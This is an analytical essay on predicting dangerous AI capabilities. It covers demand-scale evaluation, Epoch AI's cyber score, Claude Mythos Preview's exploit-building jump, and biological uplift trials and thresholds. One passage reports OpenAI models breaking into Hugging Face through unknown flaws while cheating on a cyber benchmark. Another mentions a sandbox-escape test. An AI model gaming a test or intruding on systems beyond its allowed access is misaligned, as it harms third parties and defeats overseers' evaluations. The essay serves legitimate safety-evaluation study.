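To predict where a model will fail in a series of steps, an evaluator needs to know what each step requires as well as what the model can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates questions and models on the same 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above".

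Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two record how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A separate rating shows how hard the answer is to guess. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of them its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

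A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues estimate it using only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. The estimate depends only on that model's answers, whereas factor analysis results depend on which other models are in the sample. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis cannot find an ability that every model has or that every model lacks, because scores for that ability don't vary between models. It would therefore miss a dangerous ability that no model has yet acquired.

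Zhou and colleagues give an example with four abilities. A model with levels of (1, 2, 4, 2) attempts a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Its average ability, 2.25, is well above the average demand of 1.25, but it will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. One DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on the primary-school problems of GSM8K, which make low demands, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, whose olympiad problems make demands of up to 4 or 5. It also scored slightly lower on the science questions of GPQA (59.1%) than on the easier version of OlymMATH (61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning than the olympiad problems but more scientific knowledge.

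Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) tested how well the demand ratings predict success. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and which questions the model had answered correctly. They compared it with a predictor that used numerical summaries of a question's words, and with a small language model trained to predict success from the full text.

The table shows the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 means the predictor does no better than guessing. The "new" columns cover tasks or whole benchmarks that the researchers left out of the training data.

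| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summaries | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The demand ratings have their clearest advantage on new benchmarks, the test here most like predicting an untested ability. Their predictor is also faster to train, taking about four seconds per model once the questions have ratings, compared with 300 hours for the language model.

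The comparison with average accuracy is only limited evidence against composite scores. An average gives every question the same chance of success, so it has to score 0.5 on this measure. It might still rank models well, which this experiment didn't test. In the last row of the table, three ratings that have little to do with a model's particular strengths are enough to reach 0.74 on familiar tasks, so much of the predictive power comes from knowing what makes a question hard for any model.

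Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the paper's table, the 0.88 for GPT-4o applies to familiar tasks and is not the percentage of correct predictions. On the same measure, the figure was 0.85 for new tasks and 0.83 for new benchmarks.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues bears on whether weak abilities block success. For each scale, they converted the gap between a model's ability and a question's demand into a chance of success, then combined these chances in several ways. The ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, gave a predictive score of 0.741. The geometric mean, which puts questions in the same order as multiplying the chances together, as in the five-step example, gave 0.738. A formula between the two did best, at 0.757.

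For these questions, a weak ability seems to make success less likely without preventing it. But the differences are small, and answering an exam question is very different from carrying out a long attack, in which an early failure can make later steps impossible. The first version of ADeLe has few tasks that require a model to act over many steps, and its scales don't cover navigation, images or robotics.

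ADeLe is attractive for safety testing because evaluators could rate the demands of a dangerous task from a description and compare them with a model's profile, without asking the model to do the task. Nobody has yet shown that this works for dangerous tasks, and the existing predictions are less reliable for strong reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the predictive score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very difficult questions, since a predictor can't learn a model's limits from questions the model usually gets right.

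## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in cyber ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

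Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could repair their systems before other developers' models caught up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the decision to restrict access largely to the model's cyber skills, and says the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The restriction was based on what testers had seen the model do rather than on a formal capability threshold.

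Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Outsiders can't check this, and ordinary training in writing, running and repairing code could still have taught the model much of what an attacker does. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also regards cyberattack skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

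If Anthropic is right, a composite score should have risen along with dangerous cyber ability. Checking that requires a cyber score on the same scale as a general one.

### How Epoch AI computes a cyber score

To compute its separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI takes the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index and holds them fixed. It then looks for the capability that best matches a model's scores on the benchmarks in one field alone. Suppose two of these have difficulties of 150 and 160 and slopes of 0.1, and a model scores 80% on the first and 60% on the second. The index's formula, run backwards, gives

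150 + ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.1 = 163.9

160 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.1 = 164.1

so the model's score in that field is about 164, whatever its results elsewhere.

This method doesn't work for cybersecurity because the general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks whose difficulties could be held fixed. Epoch AI therefore first pools the 34 added cyber benchmarks with the general ones and estimates every difficulty, slope and capability together. Models tested on both kinds of benchmark make it possible to place the two sets on one scale. Epoch AI then fixes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes and computes each model's score, called the Cyber ECI, from the cyber results.

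The method has a blind spot. Suppose that cyber ability has always grown k times as fast as general capability C, so that a model's true cyber ability is kC. Its expected score on a cyber benchmark then depends on α(kC − D), where α is the slope and D the difficulty. But

α(kC − D) = αk(C − D/k)

and the right-hand side is what the ordinary formula gives for a benchmark with slope αk and difficulty D/k. The fitting procedure will settle on those values and report a cyber score equal to C. Cyber ability could have been growing twice as fast as everything else for years, and the two lines on the chart would still rise together. A gap that widened gradually would mostly vanish into the estimated slopes in the same way. Epoch AI also fixes the same two models at 130 and 150 in every field, and it warns readers not to use the field scores to compare long-term progress.

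A sudden jump in cyber ability does show up in a model's score. If the model's cyber ability is kC + j, its score will be C + j/k, which lies above the line. The jump is better measured in months than in points, because its size in points depends on the unknown k, while its size in months does not, since dividing by k scales both the jump and the trend equally.

Measurements in human working time avoid the blind spot. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking tasks by how long experts need to complete them, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. From late 2024 to February 2026, that length doubled every 4.7 months. Using METR's results, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. So, at least on these two sets of tasks, cyber ability was not improving faster than software ability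 before Mythos Preview.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead (interval, 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but neither includes zero, so both models seem to have beaten the trend. On AISI's measure, both also did substantially better than the 4.7-month doubling time predicted.

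A lead in cyber is evidence of a spike only if the model's general lead was smaller. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 roughly eight points above GPT-5, which scored 150, so GPT-5.5's general score was about 158. Working back along the index's trend of 14 points a year gives an expected record of about 160 for late April, so GPT-5.5 was close to the general trend or a month or two behind it.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one straight line to the earlier scores of its best models over time and another to the later scores, ending with Mythos Preview. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the break between them fell. At 4.3 times, the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would equal more than eight months of progress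 at the earlier rate. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* uses that figure in its title but gives a more cautious estimate of half a year in its text.

| | Against the cyber trend | Against the general trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 months ahead (3 to 13) | perhaps 4 to 6 months ahead |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months ahead (1 to 5) | level, or up to 2 months behind |

By these rough figures, GPT-5.5 was more uneven than Mythos Preview, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was further ahead in cyber, but it may have been nearly as far ahead in everything else.

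The general figure for Mythos Preview is the least reliable number in the table. Anthropic compared the model only with its own earlier models, and most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic also says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look more or less exceptional. If many of the internal tests involve long coding tasks, which draw on the same skills as hacking, the general lead would partly reflect the cyber lead.

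### Why the lead was hard to see at first

In the weeks after the announcement, several people pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on cyber tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. But some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview, from before its training was complete, so the comparison was partly with a different model. Epoch AI agrees that this early version was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

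AISI tested both the early and newer versions of Mythos Preview. One of its tests simulates an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later also finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, and completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Every other model had failed all ten attempts at that second simulation.

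Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions had been equally good, the newer one would still have done at least this much better on the first simulation about 18% of the time. The result on the second simulation makes chance a much less likely explanation. The Cyber ECI doesn't include that second result because it requires the average number of steps completed, and AISI published only the number of full successes.

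The gap was also hard to see on easy tests. In October, Mythos Preview had a Cyber ECI of 165 and GPT-5.5 had 162. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 135, those scores imply results of 95% and 94%, which are too close to tell apart. On one with a difficulty of 165, they imply 50% and 43%. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic gave it on every attempt. It also completed all six of AISI's longest separate tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed five of them reliably. AISI had to limit how much text the models could produce on each task because their success rates were otherwise too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

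Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of web browsers and measures how much control it can gain through each. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard tools, though one did in two cases with a private set-up. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended within the two-hour limit, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

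Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, although ExploitBench's makers checked the transcripts. Adding a benchmark to the index also takes some judgement. ExploitGym's makers think only 60–70% of its flaws can be fully exploited, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. This raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 27%. Epoch AI says its conclusions hold for any ceiling of 50% or more.

### Building attacks and finding flaws

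To break into a system through its software, an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit, which is a working method of using that weakness to do something the software shouldn't allow. These are different skills, and most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI measure exploit building. Only one concentrates on defence. The seven-month lead is therefore mainly a lead in exploit building.

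The evidence for a jump in exploit writing is strong. Anthropic gave its models weaknesses in Firefox that Opus 4.6 had discovered and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250. The test left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two weaknesses, so the total overstates the variety of weaknesses the model could exploit. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models. It could exploit four different weaknesses in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

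Another of Anthropic's tests shows that a model's abilities to find flaws and to exploit them can improve unevenly. The company runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure a model can cause in each, from a simple crash up to complete control of the program. Mythos Preview caused 595 failures in the two mildest grades, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also caused ten in the most severe grade, where Opus 4.6 caused none.

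It is much harder to tell how far the model improved at finding weaknesses. Companies are certainly reporting many more of them. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The highest monthly total before the announcement was about 490, compared with about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July.

But these organisations also began searching much harder. Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of use, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. A fivefold rise in discoveries could come from five times as much searching with a tool no better than before, or from three times as much searching with a tool that finds 1.7 times as much for the same effort. The totals are consistent with both, so telling them apart would require running old and new models on the same software with the same budget.

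The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #2*, quotes an early sceptic who doubted that Opus would have missed the 27-year-old flaw if someone had spent as much on looking for it. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier if the tester points the model to the right part of the program, so thezvi asks for tests with identical instructions that give no hint of the answer. He accepts that defenders could have found many more weaknesses with older models, but he thinks those models essentially could not chain weaknesses together into new attacks without human guidance.

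The best-known doubts come from Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool included with most operating systems. Security researchers have examined its code for decades, and several AI tools had already scanned it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. In *#Mythos finds a #curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

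Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools had already found nearly everything that Mythos Preview could find in curl. But curl had more vulnerabilities than those tools had found. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that in the autumn the project brought forward a release to fix 22 of them. One was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated as high severity. Some may have been in newer code, and Stenberg doesn't say how people found them. Even so, the single discovery in the spring now looks more like a result of that search's limits than evidence that curl had few vulnerabilities left.

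The rate of false alarms is another measure of skill, and the results differ widely. By May, outside firms or Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 of the model's more serious findings and confirmed 1,587, or 91%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 reports. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project accepted five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because nearly all the curl reports were of low severity to begin with, the project had recently raised its standards, and Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but classed far too many bugs as vulnerabilities.

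Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which findings matter. This is partly due to its skill at building exploits, because a working exploit proves that a weakness is real. Human effort has become the bottleneck. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs.

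Even the strongest results have limits. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In another outside test, an early version of Mythos Preview was placed in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs safely, and failed to find any new way out when the sandbox was properly configured and up to date. The model could be very good at building exploits and still fail against a well-defended target, where an attack takes several steps.

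### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting access to a model limits who can use its abilities only until somebody releases an equally able one that anyone can download. In October the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. In the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart summarise an analysis by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry that places it between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), six to seven months behind the best closed models. On the general index, the average lag since January had been four months.

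Other testers have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the earlier GLM-5.2 with closed models. On short, separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, but on a long simulated attack it matched one almost seven months older. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

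| Measure | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Cyber ECI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months (11 points) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months |

The longer lag on cyber suggests that open-weight models are weaker at hacking than you would expect from their general scores, but the size of the difference is less certain. At 14 points a year, the general gap of eight points equals nearly seven months of progress, not four. The general lag is also an average over many months, while the cyber lag comes from one date. AISI says it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled in the long attack because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

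Based on the general index's four-month lag, an open-weight model would have been expected to match Mythos Preview by August, but in October GLM-5.3 was still five points short. The estimate was too early, which is safer for defenders than one that is too late. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models at this level would be widely available within six to twelve months, and the cyber lag is consistent with the early end of that range.

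### A spike or a general advance

Mythos Preview may have had a spike in cyber ability that the composite score didn't reflect, or it may have been a general advance whose effects appeared first in cyber, where a small gain in reliability can greatly increase what an attacker can do.

Events inside Anthropic support the second reading. Early in training, the company saw signs that the model would have very strong general capabilities. It was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February. The System Card reports that testing then showed the leap in cyber skills. Signs of general ability were therefore the first warning, but they didn't indicate which skill would cause trouble.

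Later models point the same way. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the Cyber ECI and 169 on the general index, so neither had much of a spike. The following month, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the general record to about five months ahead of its trend. OpenAI's models had also become capable attackers by July, when the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had used at least three previously unknown weaknesses to break into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. A rival would have been less likely to follow so quickly if one developer's special training had produced the cyber jump.

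GPT-5.5 fits this reading less well. Its general score was ordinary, but it was ahead of the trend in cyber. The lead was only a few months, so this was at most a small spike. The general index has too few cyber tests to reflect such a difference, so an evaluator who relied on it would have had no reason to examine GPT-5.5 more closely than other leading models.

A steady advance can also look like a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose an exploit takes thirty steps and all of them must succeed. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time will complete the exploit in 0.8% of attempts, and one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete it in 74%. These rates are close to the Firefox results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would be a rise of 14 percentage points, which is large but not alarming. The calculation assumes that steps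 are independent and that a model can't go back and correct a mistake. Even on this explanation the model has improved a lot, since its failure rate at each step has to fall to a fifteenth of what it was.

The second reading seems more likely for Mythos Preview, though the evidence for its general lead is Anthropic's own index. This reading only partly supports the use of composite scores. In February, a general score could have given Anthropic reason to test the new model thoroughly, but Anthropic could not have predicted from that score that exploit building would go from almost never working to working most of the time.

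## Biological threats: test scores, laboratory trials and specialised models

An attacker can build a software exploit entirely on a computer and find out at once whether it works. A biological attack is a multi-step threat that requires materials, equipment and someone able to grow and handle living things, as well as knowledge and a plan. Anthropic describes the work as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks.

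Language models can supply much of the knowledge and planning. They are less able to supply practical laboratory skill, because people learn much of it by doing the work and seldom write it down. General indexes are built from written and computer-based tests, so they don't directly measure that skill.

### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025 by the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, tries to measure some of this practical knowledge with written questions. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover problems that arise in virology experiments. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement in a list and get no partial credit. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and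 biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

Newer models score higher still. Anthropic recently updated the way it runs the test, and it reports some results from both versions.

| | Earlier version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | not given | 58% |

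Opus 5 scores higher than Mythos 5 on one version of the VCT and lower on the other. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, so although all three models score far above the experts' average, the VCT can't rank them.

The all-or-nothing marking makes the models' lead over the experts look larger than it is. If each question has five statements and the test-taker judges them independently, a score of 22% corresponds to judging 74% of statements correctly, and a score of 58% to judging 90% correctly. That is still a big difference, but it does not mean that the models know nearly three times as much virology as the experts.

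Scores on the VCT have also risen slowly compared with general ability. At the trend of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best general scores should have risen by about 20 points between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and Mythos 5.1. In the index's formula, a rise in VCT score from 44% to 58% over those 20 points implies a slope of about 0.03, less than half the slope for WeirdML, the shallower of the two benchmarks compared earlier. This estimate is rough, partly because the two VCT scores come from different set-ups and faulty questions may limit how high any model can score.

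Restricting access to the strongest models no longer keeps this knowledge from the public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, released in November, that is among the highest scorers on the VCT's text-only questions, on which experts average 21.1%.

Some tests are closer to real work than answering questions. Anthropic gives its models two long virology tasks, each covering a whole design process, and considers any score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Another test requires DNA designs that meet five criteria at once, and Mythos 5.1 managed this for only one of ten pathogens. All the models Anthropic compared got full marks on two of the criteria and differed on the three concerning biological function. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in a living system.

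### A trial with 153 novices

Most early experiments with people also tested only written work. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. They also describe an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference in quality between attack plans made with and without AI.

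*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked on tasks that together model how scientists recreate a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use leading AI models or to rely on the internet alone. They registered their plan in advance and settled the statistical analysis before learning which results belonged to which group.

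| | With AI models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |

AI made no significant difference to the main measure, which was completing the workflow. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the result is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. The AI group's true success rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the internet group's to nearly three times as high.

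The secondary results suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps of each task. The estimated probability that this effect was real ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

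### How a high score and a null result fit together

The VCT measures a model's knowledge, while the trial measures how much better people do with the model than with the internet. A model can outscore virologists on the VCT and still add little if novices can find enough of the same information online, or if they struggle with the physical laboratory work. Chan and colleagues cite another 2026 study, covering eight sets of biosecurity tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The benefit appears to be much larger for tasks without physical work.

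Novices also have to ask the right questions and notice when an answer is wrong, whereas the VCT's questions come from specialists who already know which details matter. When Anthropic had people try out Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its advice were more likely to catch its mistakes, and the others tended to carry them forward. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by about a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses, both of which a beginner would have little chance of spotting.

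The trial could also have missed a real effect. Suppose a workflow has three independent tasks, and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. About 6% of novices will complete all three, close to what happened in the trial. If AI multiplied the chance on every task by 1.4, to 56%, about 18% would complete all three. An experiment with 77 people in each group would detect even that improvement only a little over half the time. It would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 40% to 45% on each task.

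The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few months. It is weak evidence against a moderate benefit. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the trial can't show what later models do.

The study also did not test the people who may gain most. Chan and colleagues think that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis, according to which studies like this one exaggerate how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds people back. Automated laboratories could also weaken that barrier. In one experiment they describe, a robot assembled DNA correctly by following a program written by an OpenAI model.

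One trial also can't show how closely the practical help a model gives tracks its composite score. The trial tested models from a single period, which gives roughly one data point. To measure this relationship, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger models, and each repetition would need hundreds of people in a laboratory for weeks. Until then, the strong correlation between general ability and scores on written hazard tests such as WMDP provides little evidence about how much models help with the physical steps.

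### How Anthropic applies its thresholds

Anthropic can't wait for such trials, because it now releases a new leading model every month or two. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, described at the beginning, covers help with known kinds of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers help with new kinds. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

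In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model's results on Anthropic's tests differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 against the CB-1 threshold by comparing it with older models. The company wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passed the threshold, but that the model was "generally more capable than previous models", which it had already treated as having passed. It added that the virology scores were consistent with this. Anthropic had made the same argument for Opus 5 in July, comparing it with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

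General ability therefore played a part, but as a qualitative judgement, not a number. Anthropic calculates its own capability index, but in the system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 it appears under automated AI research, not biology.

If a model is better overall than one that already has safeguards, a company can fairly safely infer that it needs the same ones, because a wrong guess does little harm. The company would only have protected a model that didn't need it, perhaps because unlearning had removed its hazardous knowledge.

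Anthropic also uses general ability to decide when it can test less, where a mistake would matter more. For some models that don't advance the frontier, it may skip the most laborious checks, such as uplift trials, because they are unlikely to change its assessment. This makes sense if skills rise together, but a model that is unusually strong in biology for its general ability could be missed unless one of the less laborious biology tests detected that strength.

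### Judging the higher threshold

Anthropic bases its CB-2 judgements mainly on human assessments. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked with the model on attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 a world-leading one. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No specialist has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

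Another exercise gave the model a harmless problem. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

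Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, although that result seems to bring the model close to replacing specialists. Its reasons were that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, was overconfident about technical details, and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Five teams are also too few to show that specialists and generalists had become equal, and the result concerns only a plan for crop protection, whereas the threshold covers everything up to deployment.

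Two comparisons between models show why Anthropic doesn't rely on automated scores in this field. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests and did slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology. Mythos 5.1 outperformed Mythos 5 on most of the company's general benchmarks, but it scored a point lower on the VCT, and the biologists who had worked with both models rated it equal or worse. In these cases, neither general benchmarks nor an average of biology tests would have matched the specialists' view of which model was more helpful.

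When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it said that placing the model below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards.

In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main biological evidence in his blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams with the model again had 16 hours, this time for two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the time without it. Graders estimated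 that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

The time saved nearly doubled within seven weeks, while the model's score on Epoch AI's general index was only about five points higher than Opus 5.5's. But no submission for any model has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A composite of these results would have risen sharply because of the tasks the model was already good at.

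Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but doubts that this testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Each model is a modest improvement on the last, and Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides, in his view, by intuition. He wants the company to say what result would have put a model over the threshold. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back.

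That last possibility is the most troubling, because the discovery could come after release and need no new model. To make it first, testers would have to be as inventive as the most inventive user. The feasibility ratings offer some protection, since they measure the weak part directly and have plenty of room to rise. A jump from 3 for one model's submissions to 8 for the next model's would be obvious. But Anthropic would see the jump only when it tested the second model, and could not have predicted it from the earlier ratings.

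### Models with one skill

These models all have general scores, but Evo and Evo 2 have no index score because they can't answer a law question or repair a program. They are trained on genomes, Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every branch of life, and they predict the effects of mutations and generate new DNA sequences. A rule based on an index score would never apply to them.

These models can be very good at their one skill. Researchers used the two models to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria, and Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the resulting viruses worked. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Another team later restored a modest level of the missing ability by training the model further on such viruses.

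Specialised models are also widely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between how much a tool could help with misuse and how hard it was to obtain.

However, Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in experiments. The viruses from Evo 2 were close relatives of known ones, and a new sequence isn't necessarily harmful. A genome model also covers only the design step. Someone still has to choose what to ask for, interpret the output, and do the laboratory work. General models can already help with the first two, so the danger from a specialised model depends partly on how capable general models are. An evaluator who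 assessed only one kind of model would underestimate what a person could do with both.

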